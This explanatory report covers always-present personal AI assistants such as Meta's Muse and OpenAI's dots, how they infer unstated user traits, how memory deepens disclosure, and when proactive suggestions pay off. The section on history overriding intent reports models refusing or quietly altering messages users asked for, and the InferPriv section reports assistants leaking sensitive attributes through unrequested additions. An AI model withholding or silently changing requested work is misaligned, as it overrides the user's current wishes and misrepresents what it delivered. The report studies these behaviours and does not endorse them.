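# Always-present personal AI assistants and the gradual handover of everyday judgment

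## What an always-present assistant does and what it means to hand over judgment

An always-present personal AI assistant is a program that runs continuously for one person. It keeps a memory of that person, reads the accounts they connect to it, and suggests or takes actions without waiting to be asked. Meta, OpenAI and several rivals released such assistants to the public in the autumn of 2026. The assistants run on large language models, as chatbots like ChatGPT do, and a short exchange with one looks much like an ordinary chatbot conversation.

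The main difference between an always-present assistant and a chatbot is that the assistant can start work without being asked. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to a dinner has already noticed the invitation, decided it deserves some thought, and picked the facts that seem to matter. An always-present assistant can read the invitation when it arrives, check the week's calendar, recall what the user wrote about dinners last month, and send a recommendation with a reply attached before the user has opened the message.

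An always-present assistant takes over some everyday judgment, which means deciding what to do in ordinary matters such as replies, purchases, plans, health habits and relationships. People have long handed part of this work to secretaries, spouses and travel agents. But an assistant can see a person's inbox, bank account and sleep data together, which a secretary rarely does. People also usually make a deliberate decision to hire a secretary, whereas much of the handover to an assistant can happen without the person ever deciding on it.

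Software that offers help without being asked has a long history, and people have mostly disliked it. Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft put into Office 97, interrupted people who seemed to be writing a letter and had almost no information about them. By contrast, ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, drew on a user's chats and connected apps overnight to produce a page of suggestions each morning, though the user still had to carry them out. Before releasing its full assistant, Meta updated its Meta AI app to add a daily briefing that flags double bookings, and recurring tasks that a user sets up once and then leaves alone.

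Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, considers speaking first the thing that will make this generation of assistants stick. His argument is practical. People who can ask for anything often ask for nothing, or they try one idea that a friend mentioned and then drift away. An assistant that monitors the inbox, calendar and to-do list and nudges its user about what it finds there solves that problem, because the user no longer has to think of a use for it. (Thinking of a use is also a small piece of judgment, and it is the first one to go.)

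### Muse and dots in December 2026

Meta released its assistant, Muse, to people 18 and over in the United States on 8 September 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described the vision in an essay a month earlier. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that it was a domestic one, offering help with sleep, exercise and baking, while other companies were promising to automate office work.

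Muse looks like a text thread, but it uses a virtual computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, which the user can watch at work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. What Muse can see depends on which apps the user connects, and SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the assistant suggests ideas proactively and gives the example of a dinner party, for which Muse turns a recipe video the host saved on Instagram into a grocery list and proposes a menu. Meta says Muse can also remember the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations, so its memory can hold facts about people who haven't connected any apps themselves.

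Muse can also buy things with a single-use card number. Users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Most people use it for free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. It has no advertising. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Under that plan, Meta would earn money when a user buys something Muse suggests.

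OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. Each user gets one dot, names it, and gives it goals and boundaries. At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could create one, and Pro subscribers in most of Europe could not. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus, which costs $20 a month, and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, points out that this put OpenAI ahead of Meta with European consumers, and also ahead of Anthropic, whose Claude Duet had been in research preview since 21 October.

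A new dot has access to very little. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) writes that his dot asked for access to tools one at a time, as his tasks required them, which let him get comfortable with each step. Dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch and more than 10,000 plugins by December, including Gmail, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart, according to Syzov (2026) in *OpenAI Rolls Out the Dots Agent for ChatGPT Plus*. A dot also draws on the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT. In the Japanese edition of its launch post (2026), OpenAI promises that a dot will learn its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards for finished work.

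When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help. During that search it can read the user's apps but cannot change anything in them (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. In OpenAI's household examples from December, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, or sees that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

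Dots have gained new functions since launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) date their first unprompted text messages to 28 October. Purchases followed on 13 November, and the user authorises each one with a face or fingerprint scan. Health suggestions were added on 19 November. A dot can propose a new time for exercise when a meeting displaces it, or use connected medical records to point out preventive care the user might want. Both companies require approval for the more sensitive actions.

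Ortiz (2026) describes in *Dots opens up* how little the user has to do. She had long been sceptical of AI agents, but after she set up a dot more or less at random and typed nothing further, it began notifying her of things it had spotted, which she says amazed her. Siegler reports similar amazement. Both are technology writers, however, and Siegler thinks most people still have no idea what to do with such products, even though Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch. Nobody outside the companies has used either product for more than about three months, so evidence about how years of such help affect people has to come from elsewhere, mostly from research on automation, recommender systems and AI advice.

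### Five terms

Deliberation means weighing the options and reasons oneself before choosing an option. A person choosing between two flats deliberates when she compares the rents, thinks about the commute, and concludes that she cares most about daylight, whether or not she chooses well.

Delegation is letting the assistant make or carry out a decision. People delegate explicitly when they tell the assistant to reorder coffee whenever it runs low, and by habit when they approve the weekly menu so regularly that they stop reading it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the explicit kind in mind when he compared a dot, the company's personal agent, to a chief of staff, in remarks that CBS News quoted in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Delegation is neither good nor bad in itself, and many decisions, like when to reorder coffee, deserve little attention.

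Reliance is acting on the assistant's output. It is appropriate when the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. For example, a driver takes the suggested route on most days but ignores it when she can see that the road ahead is closed. Overreliance is following the assistant when one's own judgment or another source would have been better. A host overrelies if he keeps the assistant's booking at the usual restaurant even though he remembers that his guest disliked it.

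Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. A traveller with this bias follows the gate number in a notification on every trip without looking at the departure board, and on most trips this does no harm. Overreliance, which is easily confused with automation bias, refers to a single case, such as the trip when the gate has changed and he still doesn't check the board.

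### One invitation, five decisions

In an invented example, Nora's friend Sam writes on Tuesday afternoon to ask her to dinner on Thursday. Nora's assistant reads the message, finds four late meetings in her calendar that week and two recent messages to her sister about sleeping badly, and concludes that she is tired. It sends her a notification suggesting that she decline, with a draft reply that says she's sorry, work has been relentless, and she hopes it's a lovely evening. Nora reads the draft between meetings and taps "send".

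It is tempting to say that the assistant made a suggestion and Nora made the decision. But the event contains at least five decisions.

| Decision | What it settles here | Who makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Sam's message, out of dozens that day, needs an answer now | The assistant |
| Interpreting | The meetings and the messages to her sister mean that Nora is tired | The assistant |
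| Weighing | This week a free evening is worth more to her than dinner with Sam | The assistant |
| Choosing | The answer is no | Nora, by tapping "send" |
| Wording | The reply blames work and proposes no other date | The assistant, unless Nora edits it |

Nora still makes the choice, and she could still change the wording, but her choice is less free than it looks because declining is easier than accepting. She can decline with one tap, while accepting requires her to discard a finished draft, write a new one, and disagree with a claim about her own condition that comes with evidence.

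That claim is an inferred trait, meaning something the assistant works out about a person from other data without the person having stated it. It may well be true. But Nora may be tired because she has seen only colleagues for two weeks, in which case dinner with Sam would do her good. Her calendar is consistent with both explanations.

The hardest part to see is how the assistant weighed Nora's priorities. It put rest ahead of friendship, but the notification doesn't show by how much, or whether it mattered that Sam had asked twice before. The assistant also had to decide how to word the refusal, including whether to propose another date. That choice changes how the refusal reads, and Sam will take the message as Nora's own.

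She can still deliberate. She could read the notification, think that she is indeed tired but hasn't seen Sam since August, and then send the draft or discard it. The assistant would then have supplied a reminder and some evidence, but she would have made the judgment. An outside researcher couldn't tell from the record whether she tapped "send" after thinking about it or by reflex.

Nora could also have handed over the decision on purpose. Suppose that in January she told the assistant to decline weeknight invitations in any week with more than three late meetings. She would have made the judgment herself, once and in advance, and the assistant would be applying her rule. If she had instead given no such instruction but accepted the assistant's last twenty drafts, her friends would have received the same refusals, but she would never have decided how much her evenings with them are worth.

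Real assistants already do something close to this. When Casey Newton of Platformer tested a dot, it declined a radio show's request that conflicted with his schedule. That case is easier than Nora's because anyone can check whether two appointments clash, and a clash leaves little to weigh. Judging that someone is tired takes interpretation, and what to do about it depends on what Nora cares about. This also makes it hard to say whether she has overrelied on the assistant. Nothing like a departure board can show the right answer about a friendship, so the only comparison is with what she would have concluded if she had stopped to think, and nobody observed that.

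### The cycle

A single declined dinner hardly matters, but the event repeats, and each round changes the conditions of the next. A round has five steps: the assistant infers something about the person, it speaks, the person accepts, the assistant learns from the response, and the person changes.

The assistant infers from Nora's meetings and messages that she is tired. It notifies her on Tuesday afternoon, when she has perhaps ten seconds to spare. She might have read the same notification differently at home on Wednesday evening. She accepts the suggestion, maybe because it is right, because it sounds right, or because the draft is already there. The assistant then adds her response to its user model, the stored or implicit picture of her made of stated facts, memories and inferred traits. Her response is equally consistent with wanting to stay in and with being busy and taking the easiest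 option. If the assistant treats every acceptance as a preference, it will record that she wanted to stay in and suggest declining a little sooner next time.

The last step takes longest. Nora may come to prefer quiet weeknights, or lose some of the habit of asking herself what she wants from an evening. Sam may stop inviting her. The outcome could also be good. If she was worn out, a few free evenings and an assistant that has learned to protect them might be what she would have asked for. How strong these effects are, and how often the cycle turns out well or badly, are empirical questions. Either way, the assistant bases its next inference on a calendar and message history that its earlier suggestions helped shape. After a year, it may be quite accurate to describe Nora as someone who stays in on weeknights, and the assistant may be part of the reason she does.

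## How an assistant infers what its user has not said

Nora's assistant read four calendar entries and two messages to her sister, and concluded that Nora was tired. Inferring something about a person from records like these takes several steps, and the assistant can make a mistake at any of them.

### From messages to a user model

The assistant first logs the user's requests, its own replies, and what it reads in the connected apps. The log soon becomes too long to reread for every request, so the software condenses it into memories. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, had a language model write a short summary after each session and add it to the earlier ones. While answering, ChatGPT can also call a tool that stores a single sentence about the user for later conversations.

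Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 of these saved statements from 80 ChatGPT users. Only 4% followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something, though the researchers searched for words like "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased differently. Of the statements, 52% contained psychological information, such as the user's fear of failure when making big career decisions. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory. GPT-4o classified the statements, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

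A memory has no effect until the software retrieves it. When a request comes in, the software selects memories that look relevant and gives them to the model with the request.

So far the assistant has only kept what the user told it, but it can also infer things the user hasn't said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her position at work or how she gets on with her manager, but a model can make a decent guess at both. The paper's research tool pulls observations out of Alice's messages (she woke up with a fever again, and she says she can send a client some work tonight), looks up related ones, and writes down a conclusion with a confidence level, in this case 78% that she feels under pressure to work while ill. Because the conclusion is in writing,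 Alice could at least read it and dispute it.

An assistant may also infer things about its user that it never states in a reply. As a language model produces a reply, it turns the conversation into long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information about the user. Researchers look for that information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a trait such as age from the activations. Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations, with no language model involved, did about as well. The probes' high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had inferred these traits, because the wording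 alone was enough to predict them.

A more informative test is to change the model's supposed picture of the user and see whether its answers change too. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers and wrote those into a second copy of the model that had never seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy answered questions about the user much as the first did. They then edited the numbers to change one trait, for instance from male to female. On Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the answers about that trait, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. In one of their illustrations, lowering the inferred income makes the model recommend cheaper travel.

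The edits also flipped answers about other traits 37% of the time, and all three models tested were small. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a model can hold a picture of its user that affects its advice but isn't in the list of saved memories. An assistant can also use that picture to guess whether help is welcome, and advice that fits the picture may be easier to accept.

### How weak clues add up

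A single message rarely reveals a trait, but several weak clues together can. The standard way to combine them is Bayes' rule, which starts with the odds that the user has the trait. For each clue, it multiplies the odds by the clue's frequency among people with the trait divided by its frequency among people without it.

Suppose 5% of people in Nora's position are looking for a new job, so the starting odds that she is looking are 1 to 19. Her assistant comes across four clues.

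| Clue | Among job-seekers | Among others | Ratio | Estimate so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunch-hour calendar blocks marked "private" | 30% | 10% | 3 | 14% |
| A request to liven up her professional profile | 40% | 8% | 5 | 44% |
| An order for a smart jacket | 12% | 6% | 2 | 61% |
| A question about her notice period | 20% | 5% | 4 | 86% |

The odds end at 120 to 19, which is a probability of 86%. No clue alone would have raised the estimate above 21%.

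This result depends heavily on the clues being independent. Perhaps Nora has agreed to speak at a conference, which would explain both the profile and the jacket. If that pair is only twice as common among job-seekers as among others, the estimate drops to 56%. The starting odds matter just as much: if only 1% of people like Nora are looking for a job, the same four clues give 55%.

A language model learns something like these ratios from its training text, which is mostly about people other than the user, and it doesn't calculate the sum explicitly.

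### What models recover, and whom they misread

The idea that dull records can expose private facts is older than chatbots. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed that Facebook likes could predict private traits. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that large language models could infer personal attributes from text people had written online.

An assistant's records are longer and more intimate than either. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used the open model Llama-3.3-70B to remove messages that explicitly stated age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked the same model to guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

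They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Pakistan, precision is the share of the model's "Pakistan" guesses that were right (0.98), and recall is the share of Pakistani users that the model identified (0.53). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 0.69, so a low value of either pulls it down. The overall scores are averages of the groups' scores, weighted by group size.

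| Trait | Language model | Conventional classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The first 5% of a history was typically enough for a stable correct answer on country and gender. The country score is slightly less impressive than it looks. The filter did not target country, so clues such as local currency could remain, and writing in Portuguese identifies most Brazilians. The age score is barely better than the conventional classifier's.

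The model took 165 of the 360 women for men. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group, and it got the country wrong for a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's written explanations and found four stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. All four would tend to mislead it about a 50-year-old Nigerian woman who asks about Linux in good English. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model was applying ratios that don't hold for these users.

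A user can tell her assistant which country she lives in, but few people think to mention the traits that matter most for everyday advice, like how cautious they are with money. The assistant may well fill those gaps with stereotypes too.

Zaman and Garimella also compared sources for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT histories predicted age, education and voting preference most accurately, while search histories were better for gender, religion and income. The researchers scored each source separately, but an assistant with access to someone's conversations and browser could combine the two and achieve higher accuracy than any of these figures.

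One personal conversation can be enough for an assistant to infer details about its user. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a model play 240 people with profiles from a US health survey. Each simulated person was told to treat personal details as private, then talked to a chatbot about a difficult period. Another model read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes. It found evidence for nine of them on average, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right, so one conversation exposed about a third of the profile. In the worst case, a reader could learn that the speaker was a 43-year-old woman who worked as a medical practitioner, lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had been in counselling within the past year.

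The simulated people revealed about as many attributes as clients in real counselling transcripts, but not the same ones. They revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% in the real transcripts, and their sex in 25%, compared with 86%. The overall figure of a third is therefore more believable than the figures for single attributes. It is also easy to infer a mental health condition from a conversation about mental health. It is more surprising that mildly distressed users exposed as much of their profiles as severely distressed ones.

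### What the assistant's own messages reveal

An assistant that writes to other people can reveal what it has inferred about its user. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can recover parts of an agent's hidden user model just by making ordinary requests and observing the agent's choices.

An assistant's replies can also reveal sensitive information without anyone intending it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a memory that included records of one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals, and a separate model guessed the attribute from the reply alone. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records, and subtracted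 the correct guesses that the separate model also made when the memory contained no such records.

When told not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but the reader's top guess was still correct in 21.0% of cases. The figure was 14.6% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, 13.0% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 33.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply is lower. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason made little difference.

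Many of the leaks happened when an assistant tried to be thoughtful in ways nobody had requested. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It could have asked only whether the room had a refrigerator. The line about relentless work in Nora's draft to Sam is a smaller example of the same problem.

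However, the difference between naming an attribute and hinting at it is smaller than it appears from the numbers. A reply counted as naming Judaism only if it contained "Jewish", "Judaism" or "Jew", so a reply saying that the user observes Shabbat counted as a hint, even though most people would say it discloses the user's religion.

### How memory leads to more disclosure

An assistant's memory also affects what people later tell it. Kaneko and colleagues simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from US census records, through 80 sessions with an assistant. All the assistants wrote the same kind of session summaries, but only some could consult them in later sessions. By the later sessions, a model that read the summaries could infer more about the users whose assistants had consulted them, and the gap generally grew with time.

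Users revealed more to an assistant with memory because its replies took for granted what they had told it earlier. In one exchange, a user mentions changing shifts, the assistant treats this as known in a later session, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. With memory, 38% of replies brought up something from an earlier session. Users' opening messages were about equally revealing with and without memory, but after the assistant had replied, 18.5% of messages revealed the value of an attribute with memory, against 12.1% without. When the researchers edited mentions of earlier sessions out of the replies for ten sessions, later disclosure fell about twice as much as the effect on the very next message would predict. So each mention also makes later mentions more likely.

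A user can't easily get out of this loop. Correcting a wrong guess means revealing the right answer, and ignoring it leaves the guess in the record. Refusing to discuss the subject is also a clue. In a version where the simulated users had instructions not to state any attribute, those without health insurance refused to discuss insurance more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess "uninsured", so it was wrong more often about users who had insurance.

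Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, and for all eight the model made more new inferences with memory on. But memory also made the replies more helpful and coherent, which is why people want it. A short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them kept most of that benefit. The assistant was just as helpful, and the summaries revealed about as little as they did without memory. Anonymising the memories instead lost most of the gain in coherence.

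### When history overrides what the user wants now

An assistant that has learned what a user used to want may resist when the user changes their mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a decision with a simulated executive, who had removed an employee called Alex four months earlier. After ten rounds the executive reversed course, for example by asking for an email that offered Alex the job back. Without the earlier discussion, the five models that Yang could test wrote every message requested. With it, the six models withheld the message in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered it in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Of the 197 messages delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

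Quietly altering a message may be worse than refusing to write it, because the user may not notice. Yang tested this with 360 people, who each asked an assistant with scripted replies for a letter cancelling an investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent that letter, and 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The 60 rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people who received the letter they had asked for.

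The experiment probably overstates how easily this happens, since participants could request changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves. Many people also wavered without any interference. Among those whose assistant simply complied, 43% ended up preferring suspension. The model tests used history from one long conversation, and the effect of months of stored memories remains untested.

Users sometimes want an assistant to follow the past over the present. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, and was delighted when it later refused to. The assistant needs the user's authorisation to do this. Nora's January rule about weeknight invitations would give her assistant that authorisation, but twenty accepted drafts would not.

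### Which inferences people accept

People seem to mind being profiled less than one might expect. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own histories. The participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and 77% of the inferences as accurate. They were more curious than upset, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

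People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which scored 1.74 for comfort, than with intrusive ones they expected, which scored 3.17. One participant was bothered less by the inference that she might be socially isolated than by the system's ability to work it out. Wrong inferences also caused discomfort, including some that treated a one-off request as a habit or a class exercise as a personal interest.

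The participants also cared who would use an inference. Their comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on their behalf. An always-present assistant blurs these categories, because the company that holds the conversations also acts for the user. If Meta earns a cut of purchases, as it plans to, it will also become more like an advertiser.

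Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones from leaving the platform, and have others expire once a task was over. Several wanted to approve actions or sharing case by case. Participants were more protective of inferences about relationships than of those about interests, and more willing to tolerate an inference they found useful. These findings come from 18 people who knew AI well and were reacting to a research tool's inferences rather than ChatGPT's own, so they are better evidence about people's reasons than about how common each view is.

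### Inferred data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some facts extra protection. Article 9(1) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that it is hard to draw the line when ordinary data reveal one of these facts indirectly.

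The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 1 August 2022, in case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only through deduction. A Lithuanian law required the heads of bodies that received public funds to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive data in itself, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

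In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. An assistant that infers from a grocery list that its user is pregnant would therefore probably need an exception such as explicit consent, even if the inference was wrong. Other people's data raise a harder problem. In Meta's dinner-party example, Muse remembers the friends' dietary restrictions. A request for halal food suggests a religion, and the friends may never have consented to Muse using that information.

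The European Commission has since considered changing the rule. An earlier draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes it proposed in November 2025, would have altered the treatment of sensitive data. The Commission dropped that change from the final version, to the relief of the chair of Europe's data protection board, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

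The package still proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes as covering sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that this exception and a related one for biometric data would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large and opaque systems. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March, Latvia objected to a special exception for a single technology. The think tank CIPL argued instead, in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), that reading the sensitive categories too broadly draws effort away from the risks that matter. The proposal was still under debate in June 2026, and Article 9(1) and the Court's reading of it remained in force. Even if the exception passes, it seems unlikely to cover an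 assistant that deliberately infers a pregnancy to suggest vitamins.

Enforcing the rule against inferences is difficult. Zaman and Garimella, drawing on the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR gives people rights over the data a company collects but very little protection against what the company infers. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study could obtain their saved memories because the GDPR gave them a right to a copy. But if a trait exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply, there is no entry that a user could look up, correct or delete.

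## How an assistant decides to speak first

Once Nora's assistant concludes that she is tired, it can suggest declining Sam's dinner now, wait for a better moment, or keep quiet. It can't be sure that she wants a suggestion. If it speaks too readily, it will annoy her the way Clippy annoyed people, but if it hardly ever speaks, she might as well use a chatbot.

### The threshold rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a rule for when an assistant should speak first. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment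 without asking.

Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Let B be the gain from giving help that the user wants, and C the cost of offering help that the user doesn't want, both compared with staying silent. Speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it beats silence when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the assistant should speak when

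p > C / (B + C).

Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants help or doesn't). B and C are differences between those values, and the threshold depends only on B and C.

Suppose a wanted suggestion benefits Nora by 10 and an unwanted one harms her by 4. The threshold is then 4/14, or about 0.29. At a probability of 0.3 the assistant should speak, even though about seven in ten such suggestions would be unwanted, because the benefit of three wanted suggestions (30) exceeds the harm of seven unwanted ones (28).

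B and C change with the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold. If C increases from 4 to 12, for example, the threshold rises to 0.55. Horvitz also notes that missing a chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. By that reasoning, a rushed Nora should get more suggestions, although she also has less time to think about each one.

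A designer could extend the rule to count the thinking that a suggestion displaces. Without the notification, Nora might have spent a few minutes considering whether she needs sleep or company. If each wanted suggestion displaces thinking worth 5 to her, a number invented for illustration, B falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to 4/9, or about 0.44. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.35 should then stay silent, although it should speak under the original threshold. The original rule has no separate term for displaced thinking, but a designer could allow for it when setting the values of the outcomes.

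An assistant could easily overlook how a suggestion can replace Nora's own thinking. She notices an unwanted interruption immediately and can dismiss it, so the assistant learns that it was unwanted. But if a welcome suggestion arrives before she has started thinking, neither she nor the assistant has any record of what she would have thought.

LookOut can also ask first, which adds a second threshold. Suppose asking Nora whether she wants help has a value of 8 if she does, allowing for the moment it takes her to answer, and −1 if she doesn't. Asking is then better than staying silent when the probability that she wants help is above 0.11, and acting without asking is better than asking when it is above 0.60. The assistant should therefore ask across the wide range between the two. Nora's notification was formally a question, but it came with a finished draft, so the assistant had already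 done most of the work of acting.

LookOut let its users set the values or thresholds. Muse gives its users a rougher version of the same control through a setting for how proactive it should be.

### Waiting for a better moment

The simple rule compares speaking now with not speaking, but an assistant that stays silent can still speak later, when it knows more. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats this older rule as a special case of a longer decision in which silence includes the option to speak later.

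Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability is above the threshold. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 35% chance that Nora wants help with Sam's message. With the original values, speaking now is worth 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 4 = 0.9. But Sam's dinner isn't until Thursday, so the assistant could wait until the evening, and by then it may see Nora open the message and either answer it or leave it. Suppose this would settle whether she wants help, and that the delay lowers the value of helping from 10 to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8, about three times as much. It also gives Nora a chance to think about the invitation first.

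To time LookOut's offers, Horvitz recorded how long people looked at a message before they turned to their calendars. The time increased with the length of the message, up to a limit, and LookOut could delay its offer to match. It could also adjust the delay for a particular user based on observations of how that person worked.

Judging suggestions one at a time can also lead to too many interruptions, since a dozen notifications may each be worth sending but together disrupt an afternoon. Tang and colleagues therefore limit the total disruption from interruptions over time. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends "interruption budgets", along with short explanations of why the assistant spoke at that moment.

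In Tang and colleagues' framework, an assistant also may not send a message without permission, however much the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. If the user has accepted earlier suggestions, that can change the assistant's estimate of what the user wants, but it doesn't count as permission.

### Learning from behaviour

Nobody will assign a value to every possible interruption, so current systems try to learn from what users do. Asking people about their preferences in general terms can be misleading. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI to draft a message, but their actual choices depended mainly on how much effort the message would take to write, and urgency hardly mattered. Systems that followed the stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored them. This is a good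 argument for learning from behaviour, but an assistant that does so may learn to step in on the hardest messages, some of which are hard because they need thought.

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, gave researchers an early chance to learn from real use when an assistant should speak first. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues wanted Copilot to show a suggestion only if it would save time. They couldn't estimate this well; their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion. So they predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, which is much easier to learn because Copilot logs every acceptance and rejection. Using data on 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, they calculated that Copilot could hide a quarter of its suggestions and that programmers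 would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates both the probability n that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. It speaks when the probability of acceptance is at least C / (C + n × B). If the user certainly needs help (n = 1), the threshold is the same as before, 0.29 with Nora's values. If the probability of need is only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.67.

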